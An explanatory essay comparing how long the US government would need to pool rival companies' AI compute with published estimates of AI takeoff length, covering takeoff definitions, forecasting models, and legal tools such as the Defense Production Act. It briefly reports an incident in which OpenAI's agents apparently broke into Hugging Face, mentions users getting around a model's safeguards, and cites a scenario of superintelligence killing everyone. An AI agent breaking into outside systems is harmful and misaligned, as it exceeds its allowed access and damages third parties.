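# How long it takes to pool a country's AI compute, compared with how long takeoff lasts

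## The question and the two durations it compares

Advanced AI systems run on many specialised chips, and "compute" means the amount of calculation those chips can do. In the United States, several rival companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, each have their own chips, researchers and trained models. A trained model is stored as weights, the numbers that training produces, and each company keeps its best weights from the others. A country can therefore have most of the world's AI chips while no single project in it can use more than a fraction of them.

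Could a government pool its country's AI compute before takeoff ends? The idea already has official support. In November 2024 the top recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises it, was a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

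The deadline comes from the hypothesis that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress may speed up so much that machines far more capable than any human soon follow. Writers on the subject call the period between these two points takeoff. Whether a state can act in time depends on how long takeoff lasts and how long the state needs to pool its scattered AI compute.

### Takeoff and its speeds

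In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A chapter later he draws the boundaries differently, so that a fast takeoff can last weeks and a slow one starts at "many years".

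Bostrom considered what governments could do in each class of takeoff. Over decades, nations could negotiate treaties, train new experts and try one approach after another. Over days, they could do almost nothing they had not already planned. He thought a moderate takeoff would leave too little time to build new institutions or solve complicated coordination problems, but enough to apply existing systems. Pooling is hard to place here because it involves both kinds of task. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a US law of 1950, is an existing system that lets the president give government orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. But getting rival companies to run their chips as one laboratory looks much more like a complicated coordination problem.

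His reason for taking the shorter durations seriously is a feedback loop, which he wrote as a rough equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The effort comes from the project's staff and resources, the rest of the world, and the AI system. At first the system contributes little. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, it contributes more than the other sources combined, and each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

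Pooling raises the numerator of that fraction by giving one project more researchers and more chips on which to run copies of an AI researcher. A state that pools early may therefore shorten its own takeoff, so the two durations are not independent.

One participant in an online reading group disputed the argument for a fast takeoff while discussing the chapter under the post *Superintelligence 6*. They objected that a project would probably use up the easy gains, such as spare hardware and unread text, on the way to human level, leaving little to drive a sudden jump.

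Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different measure in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year on average, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100 percent. Ordinary growth is around 3 percent a year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because he expected someone to build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the economy.

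These definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose that two years pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. Under Bostrom's scheme, the takeoff is moderate, whatever happens to the economy. Under Christiano's, it is slow if wide use of the weaker systems had already doubled world output over the preceding four years. It is fast if companies had adopted little and output first doubled in the year after superintelligence arrived.

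The online post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how the second case could come about. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow for a long time while remaining too small to noticeably change the total, so technical progress looks gradual but the growth figures look abrupt. In a reply to Christiano, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further. He mainly expected output to grow at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence kills everyone within seconds. The statistics would then never show a year of explosive growth, and Christiano's test would have nothing to measure.

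For a government, orders, negotiations and engineering all take calendar time, so duration is the better guide. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense may last only a few years, while one in Bostrom's sense lasts decades or more. The claim that slow takeoff gives a state time to organise is therefore much bolder in Christiano's sense. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests using "long duration" and "short duration" instead, with duration measured between levels of capability.

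That still requires endpoints, and AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Endpoints based on the labour market can be quite different from Bostrom's. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model as running from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

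For the comparison with pooling, the most useful starting point for takeoff is when AI automates most AI research work, because a project's chips then begin to do the work of its researchers. A common marker for this point is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all the human programmers of a leading AI project. The common marker for the end of takeoff is superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

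### What a state has to pool

National compute is all the AI chips that a state could lawfully or practically direct. Newer chips do more work than older ones, so analysts convert the total into H100 equivalents, each equal to the performance of one Nvidia H100.

Berg and Ho estimated the American total from sales. They took Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2023 and 2024, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute in each year, and depreciated the hardware evenly over four years. That left about $99 billion worth of chips in mid-2025. Extending the trends, they projected that a national project could have roughly 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. The method omits Google's TPUs, which they put at around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. It also leaves open which chips a government could direct, since an American company may own a data center abroad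 and a foreign company may rent one in Texas.

The largest project's share is the fraction of national compute that the country's biggest AI project can use. According to Berg and Ho, consolidation would multiply the compute under the largest American project by four to five, which implies a share of 20 to 25 percent. They give that multiple in a note without a derivation, and it dates from July 2025, so it is a rough starting point at best. Shares can shift whenever a company opens a large new data center. The share also differs from the portion of chips in a project's biggest training run, since a company needs other chips for experiments and for serving customers.

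Pooling means bringing chips, researchers and model weights from several projects under one direction and into joint use. It is narrower than a "Manhattan Project for AI", which Berg and Ho describe as having three features: the government initiates it, it combines private AI resources, and investment in it reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Only the second feature is pooling. A government could spend that much on a new laboratory without combining the existing ones. Companies could also pool without any government, by merger or by contract.

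### Three degrees of pooling

A state might claim to have pooled its compute at any of three depths.

Command over the resources means that the state has the authority to decide how to use them. A president might sign an order taking command in an afternoon, and every chip could still be running the same jobs for the same customers the next morning. Bostrom's remark that a host state could nationalize any project that showed signs of takeoff is about command, as is most talk of nationalization.

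Access means that one project's engineers can run their own work on the chips. They have the credentials, the companies have cleared enough of the old workload to make room, and the project's software runs on machines that others designed and configured.

Joint use goes further than command or access. A single research programme assigns experiments and training runs across all the sites, and its staff share code, weights and results. Without joint use, five laboratories with the same owner may each keep running the same experiment. Pooling is complete only at joint use, so an estimate that stops at command or access will be too short.

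### The steps of pooling time

Pooling time runs from the first signal that pooling is needed until the pooled resources do useful joint work. It breaks into five steps.

| Step | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Signs of takeoff reach officials | Someone with authority takes them seriously |
| Deciding | Leaders weigh pooling against milder measures | The government commits itself |
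| Ordering or negotiating | Officials issue orders or bargain with the companies | The companies have a duty to comply |
| Transferring | Companies open their systems, hand over weights and release staff | The joint project can run work on the chips |
| Integrating | Engineers and managers fit hardware, code and teams together | The pooled resources do useful joint work |

Ordering or negotiating delivers command, transferring delivers access, and integrating delivers joint use.

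Bostrom argues that noticing may take time, because AI research may offer no obvious milestone before a breakthrough and officials may hear a warning without believing it. His example is the Manhattan Project. Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project had reached full scale. At the other end of the process, Berg and Ho warn that very large training runs depend on scaling experiments and on trial runs to reduce risk. These take time, so even a state that already controlled every chip would have to wait.

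Some steps can overlap. For example, engineers can start adapting software while lawyers are still drafting the order. Adding up the five durations would therefore overstate the total time, which is the duration of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

In an invented example, noticing takes three weeks and deciding takes two. The order then takes two weeks and the transfer four, while engineers spend eight weeks preparing software. Integration needs both the transfer and the software, and takes a final three weeks. The durations add up to 22 weeks, but the work finishes after 16 because the six weeks of order and transfer fit inside the eight weeks of software work. An instant order would save no time. Having the software ready in advance would save two weeks, and the order and transfer would then determine when integration could start.

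The two clocks also need not start together. If the first signal comes some time after takeoff begins, pooling finishes before the end only if

delay before the signal + pooling time < length of takeoff

A signal that arrives before takeoff makes the delay negative and gives the state a head start. Even then, finishing the pooling a day before takeoff ends would be of little use, because the pooled chips need time to do work.

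### The two claims

One claim is that in a fast takeoff, AI would go from automating research to superintelligence before any government could get pooled compute into joint use. This is clearly true for takeoffs of hours or days, unless the state has done nearly all the work beforehand. The claim is debatable for takeoffs of months to a few years, where it depends on which steps a government can prepare in advance, how early it acts, and whether partial pooling, say of the two or three largest projects, would bring most of the benefit sooner.

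The other claim is that a slow takeoff favours a laggard that can centralize. The leader is the state whose best project is ahead, and a laggard is a state whose best project is behind. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and its largest project has 25 of them. A laggard with 40 units could assemble the biggest single project in the world if it has time to pool them and the leader stays divided. But a long takeoff gives the leader the same months or years to pool its own compute. The claim therefore holds only if the laggard is quicker or more willing to centralize, or if the leader has some reason to hold back.

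Bostrom's work bears on how much a longer takeoff would help a state that is behind. He estimated that for six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to missiles with multiple warheads, the nearest follower was one to 60 months behind the leader. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so in a slow takeoff several projects would probably be under way at once.

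But one project can be well ahead of another even when both are running at the same time. In one of his examples, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover. For a project that is behind, the time before the steep part of takeoff may matter more than the total length, because that is when a larger pool of chips could still close the gap.

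## How long takeoff might last

Published estimates of takeoff's length range from a few months to more than a decade. The estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how AI research works, and partly because they define the start and end of takeoff differently.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to model takeoff. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which takeoff lasts about nine months. The newer model covers the period from the automated coder to superintelligence. Data support only some of its parameters, and the modellers describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

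### From automated coding to self-improvement

The first stage ends with the automated coder, which in this model may use at most 5 percent of the project's compute. This stage determines when takeoff starts and adds nothing to its length. To estimate when the automated coder arrives, the modellers start from measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task each AI can complete at a given success rate. The modellers guess what length of task an automated coder would need to complete and extend the trend to that point. They adjust it for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help that AI already gives researchers.

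In the second stage, AI takes over research judgement, which the modellers call research taste. An automated coder can build any experiment, but someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running and work out what the results mean. The stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, and the project no longer needs human researchers. How long this takes depends partly on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and partly on how fast it improves from there. The project still has a limited number of chips on which to run experiments, which limits how much automated coding can speed up this stage.

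In the third stage, self-improvement, AIs that do AI research design their successors. The model covers progress up to superintelligence. An AI is superintelligent if the gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations, the AI reaches this level within months of automating research. In others, self-improvement stalls and the project has to wait for more chips.

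### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

In the third stage, better taste gets more out of each experiment, but the easy discoveries come first, so each new gain takes more research effort. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of the AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last. The modellers write b for the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. Progress accelerates if b is below 1 and slows if it is above 1.

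Suppose, for illustration, that five doublings separate automated research from superintelligence, that the first takes four months, and that each later one takes b times as long as the one before. If b is 0.7, the doublings take 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or about 11 months in all. If b is 1.2, they take 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9 and 8.3 months, or about 30 months in all.

Both values of b come from the forecasters. The older model behind *AI 2027* used roughly 0.7. In the newer model's median case, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last if improvements in taste were the only driver. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of its simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the older model. These figures leave out growth in the project's compute and further gains in coding. The full model includes both, so its takeoffs are shorter than b alone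 would suggest.

With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the model gives a 26 percent chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 43 percent chance that it takes less than three. His published overall estimates are 30 percent and 60 percent. He raises the three-year figure more because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those have long lead times, so they matter most when software alone has not produced superintelligence quickly. He also thinks that a project with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

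His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. In its simulations, early takeoffs also tend to be fast, and he is not sure this is right. He suggests that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much compute would have accumulated by then.

The December version of the model let a project benefit from new algorithms without allowing for the time needed to train a new AI with them. The 2026 revision simulates the leading project's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and the fastest cases less likely. The forecasts now also explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any pause imposed by a company or government would make takeoff longer than forecast.

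### Estimates with other start and end points

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied a narrower case in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They asked how far AI could improve through better software alone, with no additional chips. Their main parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, progress accelerates, because each doubling of software more than pays for the extra effort that the next one needs. The AI Futures Project converts between the two measures with the formula

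b = 2^(1/r − 1)

so its median b of 1.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden estimated r mainly from how quickly AI systems had come to need less compute for the same performance, whereas the newer model relies on estimates of research taste.

They gave about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These figures describe how much progress fits into a year, not the time between two milestones. For example, if superintelligence were five years of ordinary progress away, an explosion that produced only three years' worth would not reach it.

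Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, gave a median of 2.9 years from 20 percent automation to full automation, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to the online post *The AI explosion might never happen*. The model estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to do all human cognitive work, and how much sooner such an AI would arrive once AI began to help with research. It is now mainly of historical interest because compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than its inputs implied.

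The blogger Scott Alexander measures takeoff from a much later starting point. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives even odds that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, written by the researcher Thomas Kwa in February 2026, covers the period leading up to takeoff. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa assumed that AI could already automate between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and his median date for 99 percent automation is in the second half of 2032. He deliberately made conservative assumptions, such as that AI never automates quite all of the work and that there is no separate stage of superhuman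 taste. He therefore presents the model as a forecast of when research becomes automated and warns that the takeoff that follows could be faster than its curves show.

| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's parameters | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 26%; under 3 years: 43% |
| Lifland's overall judgement | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30%; under 3 years: 60% |
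| Davidson's 2023 model | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate 100% of them | Median 2.9 years; 80% interval 0.8 to 12.5 |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs | AI clearly beyond top geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year: 25%; under 4 years: 50%; under 10 years: 75% |
| METR, simpler model | 25–50% of AI research tasks automated | 99% automated | Six to seven years to the median date (the approach to takeoff) |

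Lifland and Alexander disagree about how fast the last part of takeoff will go, so different endpoints don't fully explain the differences in the table. Lifland starts counting from an AI that can replace one company's programmers, which would probably arrive before Alexander's starting point, an AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge jobs. Yet Lifland thinks his longer period will more likely than not take less than three years, while Alexander gives only even odds that his shorter one will take less than four.

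### Why takeoff might be slower

Much of that disagreement is about whether AI research is limited more by researchers or by compute. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. If AI supplied unlimited researchers, they would still have to share the available compute to run their experiments.

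Kwa's model shows how much this could matter. In it, software efficiency S improves at the rate

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI has automated 99 percent of tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 percent, which multiplies their effective labour by 100. But Kwa gives labour a small exponent, and if α is 0.25, which is within his range, this raises research output only about 3.2 times. If ζ is 0.65, quadrupling compute would raise it about 2.5 times.

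In a world like this, takeoff is slower and pooled chips are most valuable. If labour counted for much more, takeoff would be faster and a government would gain less from pooling chips. Nobody has measured the exponents well. One study used changes in relative prices to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but its results were inconclusive.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the whole feedback loop into a single test. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. It would if

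return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is what Davidson and Houlden call r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the third term at 6.5. The test then depends on the middle term, and passing it requires one more point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

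For scale, one point on the index separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the product of the three terms is about 0.6. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

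The survey figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point is now worth more than before. In a short note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI could be much better at improving some parts of the training process than others. For instance, software that already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, which end when the parts that AI cannot improve hold back the rest. They also think progress may accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as coding and mathematics.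 A government might then see what looks like takeoff while superintelligence, which needs much broader ability, is still years away.

Training compute may be another limit. Some improvements to algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. In an extreme case that the economists work through, better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by the amount of training compute. Automated researchers could then come up with many good ideas that no existing cluster was large enough to use.

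People can also be the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude, its AI model, writes more of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI did 80 percent of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the job would finish at most five times as fast. An automated reviewer would remove the need to wait for human review, so this bottleneck is stronger evidence about the period leading up to takeoff than about takeoff itself.

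In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects this kind of friction to persist. He thinks extra agents and compute will bring more and more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on a related limit that would remain even after AI had automated all research. Even millions of virtual researchers working in parallel could not begin an experiment that depends on a result they do not yet have.

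These arguments make a takeoff of days or weeks hard to believe. They are much weaker evidence against a takeoff of a year or two, because in practice compute keeps growing. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still add to the progress from those chips.

### Where research automation stood in late 2026

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The share is well short of AI automating most AI research, but it would reach about half if it rose by the same number of percentage points over the next six months.

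Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress at that time. METR then published its own estimate, based on the company's internal data, on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. It did not think growth in compute explained the change.

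METR's central estimate is just short of a doubling, and its interval includes a doubling, so the result does not clearly contradict the company's. It is also compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Such a loop can double the pace of research before the pace levels off, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace without more people or chips. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

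The estimate could be too high, because it relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research work. Outsiders cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for that evidence. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

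### How much time is left when a government notices

A government cannot use the part of takeoff that passes before it knows takeoff is under way, and AI companies will usually know first. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in his reply to METR's study that outside observers and policy makers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast AI is progressing, because most research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply.

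METR's study also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to measure a speed-up. METR began working with Anthropic on 12 August, at the company's invitation, and published 12 weeks later. The speed-up had begun about a year earlier.

The two invented takeoffs from before last 11 months and 30 months, and in both the first doubling ends after four months. If an outside study begins at that point and takes 12 weeks, and the government accepts its findings the day it appears, nearly seven months will have passed. A little over four months of the faster takeoff will remain, and 23 months of the slower one. The government therefore has more than five times as long to act in the slower takeoff, even though that takeoff is less than three times as long in total.

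Faster reporting would help most in the short case. With evaluators inside the company who could confirm the change in two weeks, officials would have about six and a half months left instead of four. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators permanently, though they would report to a government only if someone arranged it.

By Lifland's overall figures, a government that took a year to notice takeoff would miss all of it in 30 percent of cases. It could avoid that by acting on earlier signs, such as a rise in the share of research that AI leads. But those signs are ambiguous, and Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways a real acceleration could fizzle out. Waiting for proof would use up months the government may not have, but if it acts on the first sign, it may reorganise its AI industry for a takeoff that does not come.

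## How long a government needs to decide and to issue an order

In 2026, American officials trying to tell whether takeoff had begun depended mostly on what AI companies chose to share. President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The arrangements since then have been voluntary, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explained in June 2026. The leading companies let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models. A new executive order added a 30-day pathway for companies to give the government access to a model for classified testing before its release, but rejected any licensing requirement.

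But a release is a poor signal of takeoff, because a company may use its newest AI for research for months before selling it, or never sell it. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners. Officials saw it early, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that uses a model to find software flaws, though, learns little about how much that model is speeding up work on its successor.

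The Treasury Department runs another channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the law has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it only into early December. Even if the law were permanent, officials would receive reports of security holes, which are at best indirect evidence about the pace of AI research.

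### How fast Washington moved in 2026

The US government can act quickly when it only wants a company to hold something back. In June 2026 it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Amazon Web Services had reportedly warned officials that users might get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising the decision without having settled who had the authority to make it. Pooling compute would require much more of a company than restricting access to a product, so the episode is weak evidence that improvisation would work for pooling.

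The response to the Hugging Face attack was much slower. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). That report and independent ones by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, appeared on 26 August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry.

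On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026).

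The accord came 75 days after the disclosure, and the appointment came five days after the accord. The order of events doesn't show that the attack led to either. In mid-September, Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails, and several AI executives were already calling for slower development.

If deciding on pooling also took 75 days, it would use more than half of the roughly four months left in the shorter of the two hypothetical takeoffs once officials accept that takeoff is under way. This may overstate the time needed, because nobody in the White House was trying to pool anything that summer, and a frightened president could decide in an afternoon. Still, the government spent those 75 days on an agreement that didn't move any chips, researchers or model weights.

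### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The DPA is the most obvious tool for a president who wants to act without waiting for Congress, but only while it is in force. Congress has to keep renewing it and has recently done so for only months at a time. The law lapsed from October to November 2025, and before that from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The November 2025 renewal lasted only until 30 January 2026, and the next one until 30 September.

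A stopgap funding law then extended it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed law extended defense production authorities. The administration was using these authorities in October. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines.

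The powers will lapse after 11 December unless Congress renews them. One bill would extend them by five years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The annual defense authorization act could also include a renewal, but its prospects were still uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts. They can arguably still place rated orders under standing contracts that already carry a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A government worried about a lapse could therefore sign a rated contract for computing time in advance and leave it unused until needed.

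Priority orders are the quickest of the DPA's powers. The government places an order with a priority rating, and the company has to fill it before its other work. Under Commerce Department rules, a company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order has the highest rating. In an emergency, officials can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the government could use priority orders to get AI chips ahead of other buyers for a public cloud, a computing service that the government would own. Dodge thinks AI chips would easily qualify as essential to national defense, since officials already treat information technology as critical infrastructure. He also says that the president must first find that the material is scarce and that defense needs cannot otherwise be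 met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires those findings only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so an ordinary priority order does not need them.

If a government needs compute quickly, chips already in data centers matter more than chips not yet made. Cloud companies sell computing time, so a rated order for it looks much like the orders that the DPA already covers. AI companies have a better argument for refusing, because the rules let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform, and a company that sells answers from its models may never have sold time on its training cluster. Its unreleased weights are even further from anything it sells. The government cannot use a rated order to obtain staff, because the DPA excludes contracts of employment.

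The DPA also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities without the government having to act as a customer. The government could tell every large operator to set aside a share of its capacity for defense work, which is closer to pooling. But presidents have hardly used allocation since the Cold War, apart from an order in April 2020 that kept protective medical equipment in the country. No court has decided whether the allocation power would let officials make one company run another company's experiments.

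Congress may also narrow this power. In *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Warren Davidson (2026) proposed limiting control of civilian distribution to one year plus a 180-day extension. Under that limit, control could last through an 11-month takeoff but would expire during a 30-month one.

Buying chips is legally simpler than taking them, but little money is available for it under the DPA. The fund that pays for DPA purchases can carry over at most $750 million from one year to the next. Dodge calculated that several hundred million dollars would buy thousands of H100s. Berg and Ho valued the American stock of chips at about $99 billion in mid-2025, so even the full $750 million would buy less than one percent of it.

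The Pentagon has asked for far more, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was part of a separate package that Republicans hoped to pass without Democratic votes. Democrats then won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so Republicans may soon lose that option. Even with the money, the government would have to wait for the chips and buildings.

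### Agreements under antitrust protection

Competing companies that shared research plans and divided up experiments could break antitrust law. Under the DPA, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, and those that join get a defense against antitrust and contract claims for what they do under it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists section 4558 of title 50, which authorizes these agreements, among the few sections that never expire, so the government could still use them if the DPA's temporary provisions lapsed.

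It is slow, however. On 11 June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*), Trump signed a memorandum that cleared the way for such agreements among weapons manufacturers. The work had taken nine months (Defense Daily, *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*), though the purpose was modest. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, told an audience that he wanted the companies' collective advice on supply chain problems (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*).

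So the Pentagon took nine months to get to the point where competitors could meet, even with a war in Iran depleting its missile stocks for part of that time. The government was faster in 2020, when an agreement on medical supplies took effect about five months after Trump declared the pandemic a national emergency. Both timelines are too slow for a takeoff with four months left, but manageable for one with 23 months left. Officials could also prepare an AI agreement years before they expected to need it.

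### Powers outside the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 works fastest. A president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the order can take effect the same day. That could stop a foreign company from renting chips in Texas and free them for others. The act does not let the president run an American company's data center. Judges may also read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs.

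Under eminent domain, or compulsory purchase, the US government can take property for public use if it pays fair compensation. A quick procedure for land lets the government take ownership as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price, though the argument over the final price can go on for years. But officials first need a statute that authorizes the purchase, and the quick procedure does not cover movable equipment such as chips. Taking a model's weights would raise a further dispute, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property and there is no agreed way to price a model that has never been on sale.

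The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still provides a narrower seizure power. If a company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, the president can take over its plant and operate it. This power might cover a chip factory, but it is much less clear that it could cover a laboratory whose product is software.

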